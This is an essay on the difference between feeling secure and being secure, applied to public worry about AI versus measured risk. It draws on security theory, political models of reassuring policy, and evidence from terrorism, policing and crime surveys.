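# Public feelings of security about AI compared with measured risk

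## Being secure and feeling secure

Security has an objective and a subjective sense. Objective security is the absence, or low level, of threats to what people value. Felt security, which many writers call subjective security, is the absence of fear that what people value will come to harm. The two usually go together, but people can be afraid when they are safe or feel calm when they are in danger. For artificial intelligence (AI), the evidence for each comes from different sources. Pollsters ask people how worried they are, in some surveys every month. Engineers, regulators and forecasters estimate how much harm AI systems do now or could do later, and the best of those estimates is the measured risk.

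A government policy on AI can make people feel safer, lower the chance or severity of harm, or do both. Tanibe (2026), in *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, a Japanese survey of how the public perceives the risks of AI, gives a practical reason to study felt security and risk together: people will not adopt a technology unless they feel at ease using it, and how at ease they feel need not match how safe it technically is.

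### Wolfers's two senses

The usual form of this distinction dates from the early Cold War. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, complained that politicians could attach the phrase "national security" to any policy they liked, and he tried to define it. Objective security, he wrote, is "the absence of threats to acquired values", and subjective security is "the absence of fear that such values will be attacked". Acquired values are things a nation already has and wants to keep, such as its independence. Both kinds of security come in degrees, and Wolfers thought no country could be absolutely secure without dominating the world.

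He then questioned half of his own definition, writing that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack "objectively" because it always remains a matter of evaluation and speculation. He still kept the distinction, since nations react differently to the same situation and hindsight sometimes shows how far a reaction was out of proportion to the real danger.

Wolfers's cases show how hard that check is to apply. After the First World War the French asked for extra guarantees, arguing that their position was exceptionally dangerous. Other members of the League of Nations wanted an objective assessment before giving in to what might be hysteria. Yet in a footnote Wolfers credits the French with more foresight than the British. The British offered short-run guarantees at Versailles, while the French insisted that the German danger would become acute only after about ten years. According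 to Wolfers, distance had long protected the United States, and it lost nothing by ignoring security. When that protection ended, its government and public were slow to notice, and by 1952 he thought the country might be becoming too fearful.

A danger, an estimate of that danger, and the feeling of security are separate things. Wolfers's doubt about measuring danger matters little for a harm that happens thousands of times a year, because the estimate can rest on a count. The doubt is much more serious for a catastrophe that has never happened, and some of the most serious warnings about AI are about such catastrophes.

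### Security for whom, and from what

Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, turned Wolfers's scattered remarks into a list of questions. He first changed the definition of security from an absence of threats to "a low probability of damage to acquired values", so that it would cover earthquakes as well as armies. A building code makes people more secure because it makes damage less likely, even though earthquakes are just as frequent. In risk analysis, the earthquake is a hazard, something able to cause harm. It becomes a risk only when there is some chance of harm and someone is exposed to it.

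For most purposes, according to Baldwin, a claim about security should answer at least four questions. A made-up case of AI fraud shows what the answers look like:

- Security for whom? People over 70 who hold a bank account in a given country.
- For which values? Their savings.
- From which threats? Callers who use AI to copy a grandchild's voice and ask for money.
- How much? No more than one successful fraud a year for every 10,000 account holders.

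Comparing policies also requires stating the means, the drawbacks and the time period. The bank might hold large transfers for a day, which would leave the hazard, a program that can copy voices, unchanged. The hold would inconvenience customers and might work for only a year or two before the fraudsters adapt.

Whether people are safe from AI can depend on which harm is being considered. Tanibe asks how people perceive the risk that developers will train AI on their social media posts and shopping records. Pensioners, for example, may have good protection for their savings and almost none for their privacy. A poll on worry about AI in general is therefore not directly comparable with a measured risk for one particular harm.

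Baldwin includes the subjective sense of security by treating peace of mind as one more value that a person might want to protect. It competes with other values for resources, and an extra unit of it is worth more to frightened people than to calm ones. *The Meaning of 'Security'*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on international politics, argues for dropping the subjective sense altogether, because feeling secure is just believing, rightly or wrongly, that one is secure, whereas being secure does not reduce to any state of mind. The chapter also warns that a psychological definition would let irrational phobias determine how money is spent.

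That warning has force, but feelings about security are not just beliefs about risk. Some air passengers accept the accident statistics and are still anxious when they fly. Their perceived risk (how likely or severe they believe a harm to be) is low, but their anxiety is high, and it makes them worse off even though the aircraft is safe. Perceived risk also has distinct parts, and Tanibe measures how likely people think a problem is separately from how serious they think it would be.

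### Four combinations

Crossing the objective with the subjective sense gives four cases.

| | Feels safe | Feels unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Is safe | Sleeping behind a locked door in a street with almost no burglary | Flying on a commercial airliner |
| Is unsafe | Living above a cellar full of radon gas | Driving on black ice |

Radon is an odorless radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently find people rating nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and radon and medical X-rays as much lower ones. Most radiation experts see less risk than the public does in nuclear power and its waste, and more in radon and X-rays. People who are unworried about radon in their homes have a false sense of security, meaning they feel safer than the measured risk warrants.

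The table is a simplification, since both scales are continuous. It also doesn't show how hard it is for people to place themselves in the right cell. *The Meaning of 'Security'* gives the example of the *Titanic*. Most passengers believed that the ship could not sink, so they would have placed themselves in the top left cell. Calm feels the same whether or not it is justified, so moving someone from one row to the other takes outside evidence.

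Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, brought the distinction to a wide readership. In *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, Schneier (2008) wrote that security "is both a feeling and a reality". English uses one word for both, which causes confusion, while Danish has *sikkerhed* for the reality and *tryghed* for the feeling. In his view, people can be made to feel more secure either by making them safer and hoping they notice, or by changing only the feeling and hoping they don't notice. He coined the term "security theatre" for measures of the second kind.

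In his account, feeling and reality converge when people have enough good and bad examples to learn from and emotion doesn't interfere too much. Buyers of a new burglar alarm can look at crime rates and will soon know whether the seller is a fraud. But if there were no attacks before or after a new anti-terrorism system was introduced, nobody can tell whether it worked. AI has problems of both sorts. Voice-cloning fraud can happen often enough for the public to learn from it, but a catastrophe that has not happened provides no examples.

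### Why feelings depart from frequencies

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and three co-authors asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants rated each item on nine scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, how well science understands the risk, and whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The nine scales reduced to two dimensions. "Dread risk" covered hazards that are catastrophic, certain to kill and instinctively frightening. "Unknown risk" covered hazards that are new, involuntary, delayed in their effects and poorly understood.

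Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. Some participants judged benefits, and others judged risks by giving the least risky item a score of 10 and scaling the rest against it. Nuclear power scored 64, motor vehicles 50, commercial aviation 34 and X-rays 20. Cars kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does, so those judging risks put the two in the wrong order, at least by the yearly count, even though they had been told to consider the risk of dying.

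The order of the 30 items had hardly changed in almost four decades, although the actual risks of many of them had. Dread mattered more than it had in 1978. A small paid online sample cannot represent the whole country, and the order could stay the same even if every risk on the list fell. Still, this is the result one would expect if people respond to the character of a hazard and only loosely to its death toll.

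This does not show that the public is simply wrong. A count of deaths leaves out whether the victims chose the risk and whether they shared in the benefits, and people can reasonably care about both. A yearly count is also a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster that has not yet happened. The abstract of Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) states that well-intended policies may be ineffective without an understanding of how people think about risk.

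Probability neglect is a different mechanism, named by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 2002. He argued that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For the loss of $20, which stirs little emotion, the answers were $1 and $18. The payments were hypothetical and the shock was a minor harm, so the figures do not carry over to disasters. But if the pattern holds, safety work may not calm people by itself, because a policy could cut the chance of a dreaded event a hundredfold and the people it protects might feel little safer.

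Neither finding quite explains why people stay calm in real danger. *The Meaning of 'Security'* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed in a 2006 newspaper piece that the human brain responds to threats that are intentional, morally offensive, immediate and sudden. He wrote that terrorism has all four features and global warming has none. He also noted that people worried more about anthrax, which killed roughly no one each year, than about influenza, which killed between 250,000 and 500,000. Gilbert was writing to entertain, and his evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but his list fits radon well, since radon has none of the four features.

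AI is new, its developers cannot fully explain how the most capable models reach their outputs, and some researchers warn of deaths on a mass scale. People tend to fear hazards with these features more than their record of harm would suggest. But a slow change in how lenders or employers use software to judge applicants is unlikely to alarm people, and it could do a good deal of harm before many of them noticed.

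### Two schools that question the split

Securitization theory belongs to the Copenhagen School of international relations, and its main text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their view, an issue becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience accepts the claim. The issue then gets priority and money, and sometimes the normal rules of politics are suspended. They compare presenting an issue this way to making a promise or a bet, which a person does by saying the words. They argue that defining "real security" outside politics helps neither politics nor analysis, and that it is more useful to study who can get a problem treated as a security matter, and under what conditions.

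The theory explains things that a table of risks cannot. In 1989 Jessica Tuchman Mathews argued in *Foreign Affairs* that national security should include resources, the environment and population. Others, including Paul and Anne Ehrlich in a 1968 bestseller, had already raised much the same alarm. *The Meaning of 'Security'* attributes her greater success largely to her standing as an insider, her choice of a journal that officials read, and the winding down of the Cold War.

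The same chapter argues for keeping the objective sense. In 2002 and 2003, the administration of George W. Bush persuaded its audience that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were a threat. The weapons did not exist, but we can say so only if the facts do not depend on who was persuaded. Churchill's warnings about Hitler, in contrast, failed to persuade, but the danger was no smaller.

A securitization theorist can reply that the theory only describes how political actors label dangers as security threats, not whether the threats are real. If so, the theory is compatible with the distinction between being secure and feeling secure. But part of the criticism still holds, because people with standing and interests decide which dangers anyone investigates, and therefore which dangers have a measured risk at all. If nobody has tested an AI system for some hazard, the lack of a measurement is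 not evidence that the system is safe.

Ontological security theory challenges the split in another way. The psychiatrist R. D. Laing introduced the term in 1960, the sociologist Anthony Giddens applied it to modern life, and Jennifer Mitzen and others later extended it to states. They hold that people need a stable sense of who they are, sustained by reliable routines, before they can act at all, and that this need is distinct from bodily safety. The two needs can even conflict, as Mitzen argued, because states may cling to a dangerous rivalry to preserve their sense of identity. A translator who has not been robbed or injured still suffers a loss of this kind when software takes over her craft and it loses its point.

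Baldwin thought his scheme could cover such cases by treating identity as one more answer to the question "which values?" People already take measures to protect it, as when an individual sees a psychiatrist or a state rewrites its immigration laws. That works up to a point. Harm to savings, health or privacy can exist without the fear of it, and the fear without the harm, but a sense of self is partly made of feeling. Someone who has lost all confidence in who she is cannot be told that she is objectively fine and only feels otherwise, because the feeling is a large part of what she has lost. If the ontological school is right, the distinction between being secure and feeling secure still applies fully to accidents, crime, fraud and catastrophe, but much less to identity and routine. Surveys of worry about AI probably pick up both kinds of concern, and only the first kind can be compared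 with a measured risk.

### Where measured risk comes from

For AI, estimates of that risk draw on three sources. Regulators, insurers and researchers count past harms, such as crashes of self-driving cars. Developers and outside evaluators test what dangerous things AI systems can do and whether their safeguards hold. For risks that counts and tests don't cover, researchers ask experts for their judgement, ideally as probabilities for clearly defined events.

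## Political theory and models of why governments reassure

A government can have good estimates of risk and still spend money on measures that do little to lower it. Frightened voters and cynical politicians could explain this, but political scientists have also offered explanations in which officials are sincere and voters reason well. Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, argued from 1960 onwards that a law can calm a worried public while organised groups take the material benefits. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita reached a related conclusion in 2007 with a formal model of counterterrorism, in which the problem arises because voters can see some measures but not others.

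### Edelman on laws as reassurance

By 1960, studies of American business regulation had often found that statutes did not deliver what they promised, yet the people they were supposed to protect seldom protested. The usual explanation was apathy. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), Edelman objected that apathy is a state of mind, which nobody can observe, and wrote instead about quiescence, meaning that a group keeps quiet. A group may keep quiet because it has no interest in the matter, sees no prospect of change, or is satisfied by the policy. People may want resources from a policy, by which Edelman meant goods or the freedom to act, or they may want symbols that a threat to them is under control. A statute that supplies only the symbols is a reassuring policy, one that raises felt security whether or not it reduces the risk.

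In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), Murray Edelman contrasts small, organised groups, which have precise information and want specific, tangible things, with large, unorganised publics, which have inexact information and respond to signs that somebody is suppressing a threat. The economist Arnold Kling quotes the book's central passages in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). Edelman thought that antitrust policy, public utility regulation, banking controls and curbs on management and labour were useful to most voters largely as symbols. In his view, reassuring the public allows organised groups to make "greater claims upon tangible resources". He also thought that the parts of a regulatory statute that least affect who gets what receive the most publicity. As one example, he wrote that the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, was most emphatic about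 public service when it allowed ownership in an area to become more concentrated, or let licences change hands at inflated prices.

Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, explained the mechanism with gas and electricity prices. He argued that customers would protest and demand public ownership or strict regulation if private companies could raise their rates at will, but that few people object when a state commission approves the same increases. Economists had concluded that utility laws typically did little to keep rates low, but most people still found it reasonable to think that rates would be even higher without them. Customers rarely know which price ceilings protect them and which exploit them. According to Edelman, such ambiguity, combined with widespread anxiety, makes people eager to believe that a well-publicised government action works as intended.

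Symbols stop reassuring people who can see the effects for themselves. Slum residents who want a traffic light, for example, know whether they have one. Edelman thought that civil rights laws reassured affluent liberals, whose own rights were fairly safe, but not a black person whom the police had arrested on false charges and beaten.

Governments can reassure the public in this way without deceit. Officials want reassurance too, and Edelman thought the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them. A minister who announces a new body to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) may sincerely expect it to prevent harm. Hardly any voters could check whether she is right, and many are anxious about AI, so both of Edelman's conditions hold.

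### Objections to Edelman

Kling applied the argument to a consumer protection agency for financial products that the United States was setting up in 2010, and to Elizabeth Warren, who had a role in it. He expected her to provide the reassurance while the banks kept the real resources. One of his readers asked why, if so, financial interests were fighting Warren. Another suggested that they might only be pretending to. That answer makes the theory impossible to refute, because lobbying for a law and lobbying against it would both fit. A fair test requires naming in advance a benefit that a working law would give people, such as lower prices, and then checking whether they received it. Edelman could cite such studies for utility rates, which makes his case stronger there than as a general account of politics.

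Later events undercut his example of pollution law. In 1973 he wrote that people who feared ecological catastrophe felt they had won when new statutes passed, though it was far from clear that the statutes provided the money or the will to enforce them against influential polluters. According to Melnick's 1998 essay on environmental policy, *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, American firms then had to spend enormous amounts on pollution control, and regulation became broader and stricter over time.

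Melnick was replying to other writers, including Marver Bernstein, who argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions begin as crusaders and end by surrendering to the industries they regulate, because the public soon stops paying attention. Reformers of the 1960s and 1970s wrote environmental statutes with this argument in mind, including detailed rules, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue. Outsiders can easily see a missed deadline, so provisions like these remove some of the ambiguity that Edelman's mechanism depends on.

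Organised interests did sometimes profit. Melnick describes how environmentalists joined with eastern producers of dirty coal in 1977 to require scrubbers, devices that clean the smoke from power stations, although obvious alternatives were better for the economy and the environment. This case fits the pattern Edelman described. But the coal producers needed the environmentalists to win, and Melnick finds no proof that such successes are common.

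A public that keeps paying attention can get more than symbolic reassurance. In Weingast's (1978) model, a regulatory agency will, under certain circumstances, provide benefits to unorganised groups for as long as the issue affects how they vote. Environmental groups kept voters' attention on their issue with few resources by labelling the legislators with the worst records "The Dirty Dozen". If Weingast is right, a law that succeeds in reassuring voters can harm them, because voters who feel safe may stop voting on the issue and the agency then has less reason to serve them.

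Edelman's view of the public is also a weakness. He wrote that large numbers of people think in stereotypes and cannot tolerate ambiguous or complex situations. *On Idiocratic Theory*, part of a later exchange about his work, objects that he never worked out how to study people who are neither knowledgeable nor completely ignorant. Formal modellers avoid this difficulty by assuming that voters draw correct conclusions from whatever they can see.

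### Bueno de Mesquita's model

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models the interaction of voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government's preferences differ from the voters'. It may care less about stopping attacks, and it may also pursue private benefits (rent-seeking), such as contracts for friends or pet projects. If the government wanted exactly what voters want, its provision of counterterror would not be suboptimal in this way.

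Voters see only some of the protection that the government provides. Bueno de Mesquita assumes that each measure voters can see works against one tactic, as passenger screening does against hijacking, while the measures they cannot see work against many kinds of attack. For example, an informer inside a terrorist group might expose a planned hijacking or bombing, but would be useless once everyone knew about him.

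The terrorists respond to the defences by switching tactics, so defending against a single tactic is worth less the more alternatives they have. Suppose a group can choose among five kinds of attack, each of which would do 10 units of harm, and the government halves the harm from one of them. The group picks another and still does 10 units of harm. The government would have to defend against all five to bring the harm down to 5, whereas one general measure that halved the group's capacity would have the same effect.

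Voters can see airport scanners, but they can't tell whether a minister who claims to have spent a million on secret intelligence actually gave the money to friends. They therefore have good reason to demand more visible protection than they would want from a government they fully trusted, and a government that wants another term has good reason to supply it. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the politically optimal strategy can be quite different from the one that maximises security, because electoral pressure leads the government to put more into observable measures than is best for society.

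He finds that the problem is especially severe when the government puts great weight on rent-seeking, when it cares less about counterterrorism than voters do, and when terrorists have many tactics to choose from. The last condition is the most troubling, because having many possible tactics also makes defending against each one separately a poor use of money.

As a remedy, he considers having voters make re-election more valuable to the government, for example by demanding less of it on matters other than security. A government under less pressure over roads and schools keeps more of the benefits of office, so it has more to lose if voters throw it out. This would be hard to arrange, because voters would have to accept worse roads and schools, and millions of people would have to agree on the bargain and stick to it. Since the problem comes from politicians and voters having different priorities,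 voters could also look for politicians whose priorities are closer to their own, but priorities are hard to observe too.

In this account, visible measures win votes because they show effort, even if they don't calm anyone. Soldiers at a railway station may well make passengers more nervous. The measures are also not security theatre in Schneier's sense, because passenger screening can stop hijackings. But the same money would have bought more protection elsewhere.

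### A budget example

The size of that loss depends on how strongly elections favour what voters can see. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from Bueno de Mesquita's paper. A government has a budget of 1. It spends x on visible measures and 1 − x on hidden ones, and the result is

risk reduction = √x + 2√(1 − x)

The square roots mean that each extra bit of money does less good than the last, and the factor of 2 means that a given sum does twice as much good when the government spends it on hidden measures.

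At the best split, the government gains nothing by moving a little money either way. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition:

1/(2√x) = 1/√(1 − x)

The left side is the protection that a little more visible spending adds, and the right side is the protection lost by taking that money from hidden measures. Squaring both sides gives 1 − x = 4x, so x = 0.2. Risk reduction is then √0.2 + 2√0.8, or 2.236.

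Now suppose elections lead the government to give visible measures w times the weight that their effect on risk justifies. The government chooses x to maximise w√x + 2√(1 − x). The condition becomes w/(2√x) = 1/√(1 − x), so x = w²/(w² + 4).

| Weight on visible measures (w) | Share spent on visible measures (x) | Actual risk reduction | Loss of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.236 | None |
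| 2 | 0.5 | 2.121 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.789 | 20% |

When visible measures count double, the government spends two and a half times as much on them as it should, but protection falls by only 5%. The loss is small because protection changes little near the best split. It falls faster further away, and a government that spent everything on visible measures would lose 55% of the protection it could have had. One that spent nothing on them would lose about 11%, which is still worse than an even split. These losses depend on the numbers chosen. Bueno de Mesquita's argument gives the direction of the error, but measuring its size requires evidence about real budgets.

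### Deterrence and learning from results

The example assumes that visibility does not itself reduce risk, but sometimes it does. A burglar who sees an alarm box may leave the house alone, and a firm that sees inspectors at work may stop cutting corners. If deterrence made visible measures twice as effective, risk reduction would be 2√x + 2√(1 − x), and the best split would be x = 0.5. In the original example, that even split reduced risk by 5% less than the best one. Critics therefore can't show that a government is trying to win votes just by pointing to a budget full of visible measures. They also need to know how well the measures work, and whether they prevent harm or shift it to other targets.

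Voters can also judge a government by its results. If a bank regulator's hidden work cuts cases of voice-cloning fraud from 10,000 a year to 5,000, voters can see the drop in the figures and reward the work without understanding it. An incumbent who expects this has a reason to fund whatever lowers the count, and less reason to favour visible measures. This works only if the harm happens often, somebody counts it honestly, and policy can reduce it before the next election.

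Rare harms fail that test badly, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careful government uses hidden measures to hold the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, while a careless one leaves it at 2%. The chance of a four-year term without a catastrophe is 96% under the careful government and 92% under the careless one. A voter who initially thought the two equally likely should, after a quiet term, raise the probability that the government is careful from 50% to 51%. Eighty quiet years under an unchanged policy would raise it only to about 69%. A catastrophe would be more informative, but the probability that the government had been careless would still be only about two in three.

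Unprecedented harms are even harder for voters to judge, because voters do not know that the relevant numbers are 1% and 2%. As with Schneier's anti-terrorism system, a term of office without an incident can make people feel safer without showing whether the precautions worked.

Fox and Van Weelden, in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model a policymaker who wants to keep his job. The person or public he serves can't see his ability or his actions, and must infer his ability from what happens. When a crisis could be catastrophic, it is in their interest for him to take preventive action, but if the crisis is rare enough, he doesn't. He instead puts his effort into other work that benefits them, because it is more likely to show results before they decide whether to keep him.

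Distrust can keep prevention low even when voters know that it is too low. In the model in Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), politicians know their own motives but voters do not. Fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than would be best for voters, yet still re-elect them at very high rates. This is partly because a politician who requests a large prevention budget may expect to profit from it. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that voters are less willing to fund protection against climate change if policymakers seem to benefit from it. Findings on how real voters treat preparedness conflict. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) found that voters reward relief but not preparedness, while *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) reports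 robust majority support for prevention.

Career motives can also lead to too much protection. Boing Boing's *Probability neglect* (2011) quotes the abstract of a study of counterterrorism decisions, which suggests that policymakers may respond to the blame they expect if they fail to prevent an attack, when they should be weighing how likely each attack is. This is consistent with Fox and Van Weelden, because politicians can expect blame for a kind of attack that voters already have in mind, and much less for a catastrophe that few voters have imagined. Career motives could therefore lead governments to spend too much on preventing a repeat of a recent disaster and too little on preventing one that has never happened.

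### Visible and hidden work on AI safety

Accords, institutes and pledges are the visible part of AI safety policy. The public can watch company heads sign a document, as happened at the White House in September 2026, or read that a government has opened an institute to test AI models. These measures may also lower risk, for example if an institute's staff find a dangerous fault before a model goes on sale. Few voters, though, could say how much access the testers had or what they missed.

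The public sees almost none of the work that protects a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Protecting them means limiting which employees can reach them, watching for unusual transfers and hardening the computers that hold them. If no weights are stolen, outsiders can't tell whether the protections worked or nobody tried to steal them. Internal monitoring is also hidden from the public. Developers can check what their models do inside the company, including unreleased models, and a good monitoring team may catch a problem that outsiders never hear about.

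Bueno de Mesquita's reasoning applies best to deliberate attackers. A thief who can't get through a developer's network might bribe an employee or go after a supplier, so defending one route may only redirect the theft. Software faults don't adapt to defences, so for accidents the argument depends on the difference in what voters can see.

The budget example fits AI less well, because companies do most of the hidden work and governments have to require it, pay for it or check it. A minister who hires engineers to inspect a developer's security spends money on something voters will probably never notice. She also asks a well-organised industry to accept a real burden. This raises Edelman's worry again that the public will get the announcement while the companies keep their freedom to act. Melnick's environmental statutes suggest that she can do better if the law sets deadlines that outsiders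 can check.

Bueno de Mesquita assumes that voters cannot observe some measures. For AI, that is partly a matter of choice. A developer can't publish details of how it guards its weights without helping thieves, but it could publish how often its monitoring found a serious problem and how long the repair took, usually at much less risk. Voters could then give some credit for work they can't see now.

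## Evidence from terrorism, crime and disasters

Researchers have decades of opinion polls on terrorism, crime and natural disasters, along with counts of deaths, thefts and damage. They can compare how safe people feel with how much harm they suffer, and occasionally test how a policy affected both.

### American fear of terrorism after 2001

In a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart collected Americans' answers to repeated poll questions about terrorism. Just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 58% said they were very or somewhat worried that they or a family member might become a victim. By the end of that year the figure had fallen to around 40%, where it stayed for the next decade and a half. Soon after the attacks, over 70% also thought that another one with a large loss of American lives was likely in the near future,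 and about as many still thought so in late 2013.

In the years after the 2001 attacks, the United States increased its spending on domestic security by well over $1 trillion in total. Mueller and Stewart put an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack at home during that period at about one in 50 million. The annual chance was about one in 8,200 for dying in a car crash and one in 22,000 for being murdered. Yet polls found similar levels of worry about terrorism and violent crime.

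The spending may be the reason the number is so low. Mueller and Stewart doubt it, because the authorities found no al Qaeda or ISIS cells in the country and most of the plotters they caught were amateurish. That is suggestive, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. Mueller and Stewart's finding that Americans did not feel safer holds whether or not the spending worked. Even the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 raised confidence in the government's efforts for only a few months.

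They argue that fear of Islamist terrorism lasts mainly because people imagine a large, hostile and rather spooky conspiracy abroad behind each attack. By contrast, after an American extremist killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, over 40% of respondents worried about becoming victims of terrorism, but that share fell considerably within a few years. They compare the fear of Islamist terrorism with the fear of domestic communists. About 40% of Americans thought communists at home were a great or very great danger in 1954, and 30% still did in the mid-1970s, when the press had stopped writing about them. The comparison is plausible, but it rests on very few cases, and the 2001 attacks were also far deadlier than the one in Oklahoma City.

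Mueller and Stewart thought that the communist case pointed to a modest decline in the second decade after 2001, and something like that seems to have happened. Smeltz and Sullivan, in *21 Years after 9/11, Americans Are Less Concerned about Terrorism*, report that nine in ten Americans saw international terrorism as a critical threat to the country in 2002, and 58% did two decades later. They asked about the threat to the country, not to the respondent's own family, so the two series are not directly comparable. Still, the drop is evidence that such a fear can decline.

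People who tell a pollster they are "somewhat worried" can also mean different things. The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem never rose above 20% after 2002, so it was on people's minds, compared with other issues, much less than the worry figures suggest. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*, used a national telephone survey to separate anxiety about terrorism from the perception of a threat. The minority who were highly anxious after the 2001 attacks supported military action less and were more inclined to want America to withdraw from the world, but perceiving a threat made people want retaliation. A government that knows only how many people are "worried" therefore can't tell which policies they want.

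Fear also put people at greater risk. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Mueller and Stewart report that hundreds of them died on the roads as a result.

Mueller and Stewart advise officials that, since they can do little to reduce the fear, they are free to spend money where it saves the most lives. This is hard to reconcile with their other main claim, that public fear drove the excessive spending. If voters demand visible protection and punish governments that withhold it, as in Bueno de Mesquita's model, officials do not have that freedom.

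### Guards, barriers and patrols

National polls cannot show how visible security affects the people who walk past it. A 2011 Danish study ranked the things that make people feel more or less safe in a crowded place. Dalgaard-Nielsen, Laisen and Wandorf (2016), in *Visible Counterterrorism Measures in Urban Spaces*, report that fences, cameras and uniformed guards apparently made Danes feel safer, whereas many scholars critical of visible security in cities believe that it frightens people. The result surprised the researchers, who suggest that high trust in Danish society may be one reason for it. If so, the same measures might have a different effect in a country where people distrust the authorities.

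In July 2011 a car bomb in the government district of Oslo, Norway, killed eight people and wounded more than 200. *Security interventions and perceived safety and threat following workplace terrorism* (2020) surveyed ministry staff 10, 22 and 34 months later. In the first round 1,493 people took part, and in the last 1,009. The researchers matched the answers to records of the roadblocks, guards, high-security doors and bulletproof glass that each ministry had put in place.

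Staff felt somewhat safer where there was more visible security. In one version of the analysis, each extra point on the study's scale of installed measures was associated with 14% higher odds of a higher safety rating. In the fullest version, which covered fewer ministries, the result could more easily have been due to chance. The passage of time is also hard to rule out as an explanation, because security measures accumulated over the same two years in which the memory of the bomb was fading. There was no clear effect on whether staff thought another attack was only a matter of time. If the link is real, the measures may have made people feel safer at work without changing how likely they thought an attack was.

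Evelien van de Veer and her colleagues found that seeing police can make some people feel less safe. In Amsterdam, they asked shoppers how safe they felt at that moment, some with two to four officers in view and others with none. Resource's *Blue uniforms not reassuring everywhere*, from van de Veer's university, reports that the study covered 209 passers-by in three relatively safe neighbourhoods. Jarrett's *It's not just criminals who feel unsafe when the police are around* (2013) reports that the police made no difference overall, but men felt less safe when officers were nearby.

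The team then showed 124 students photographs of street scenes, some with a police officer added. Students rated an alley covered in graffiti as safer with an officer in it, and a leafy residential street as less safe. The effect appeared in both sexes but was stronger among men. Van de Veer thinks that people who see police assume something is wrong. In the alley they already know there may be trouble, so the officer offers help without alerting them to a new danger.

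This explanation also fits the Norwegian ministries, where people already knew that an attack was possible without seeing a roadblock. Other evidence fits less clearly. Several studies have found that pupils feel less safe in schools with more visible security, though schools with more violence are also likely to install more security. In a Croatian survey, Borovec (2019) linked police car patrols to a lower sense of safety, and recommended foot patrols and more ordinary contact with residents. The surroundings may also matter more than the police. Hill, Pollet and Nettle (2014), in *Disorder affects judgements about a neighbourhood*, found that signs of disorder changed how people judged an area, but police presence did not.

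None of these studies shows whether the patrols reduced crime. Earlier research found large effects on crime when many more police were deployed after terrorist attacks, but smaller, more routine increases may do much less. *Police Patrols and Crime* studied a scheme that increased police presence, confirmed by satellite trackers on officers, in more than 6,000 small areas, and found no detectable effect on crime. A patrol in a quiet street could therefore make residents feel less safe without reducing crime.

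### Falling crime and the reassurance gap

In England and Wales, the official crime survey had shown crime falling steadily since 1995, yet two-thirds of respondents in 2002/03 believed it had risen over the previous two years. Police chiefs called this the "reassurance gap". The government provided £5 million over two years to test a new kind of policing that might close it, and the National Reassurance Policing Programme began in 16 neighbourhoods in October 2003.

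The programme drew on the criminologist Martin Innes's idea of "signal crimes". In his view, some offences affect people's sense of safety much more than others, and graffiti or rowdy teenagers may affect it more than one would expect from the crime statistics. Police in the trial areas asked residents which problems mattered most, worked with them and other public services to deal with those problems, and put familiar officers on the streets.

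In *An evaluation of the impact of the National Reassurance Policing Programme*, Tuffin, Morris and Poole (2006) measured the programme's effects on crime and feelings of security. They paired six of the programme's neighbourhoods with similar ones outside it and interviewed about 200 people in each area by telephone, at the start and again a year later.

| Change over one year, in percentage points | Trial areas | Comparison areas |
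|---|---|---|
| Say the local police do a good or excellent job | +15 | +3 |
| See police on foot at least once a week | +15 | +4 |
| Feel safe walking alone after dark | +1 | −3 |
| Trust many or some of the people in the area | +3 | −2 |

The share of people who had been victims of crime also fell by five points more in the trial areas. Police records were more mixed, with total crime falling significantly more than in the comparison area in two of the six places. But the policy, though aimed largely at feelings, seems to have reduced real harm as well, probably because the police dealt with actual damage and nuisance.

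The programme's effect on fear was smaller than its effect on people's opinion of the police. Most of the difference between the two groups of areas in feeling safe after dark came from a decline in the comparison areas. Worry about most kinds of crime fell in both groups, so without the comparison areas the evaluators might have credited the programme with an improvement that was happening anyway. Of the eight kinds of worry measured, the programme reduced only the fear of physical attack by strangers. Residents became less likely to expect the graffiti and property damage that the police had targeted, but no less likely to expect burglary or robbery, which were not targets.

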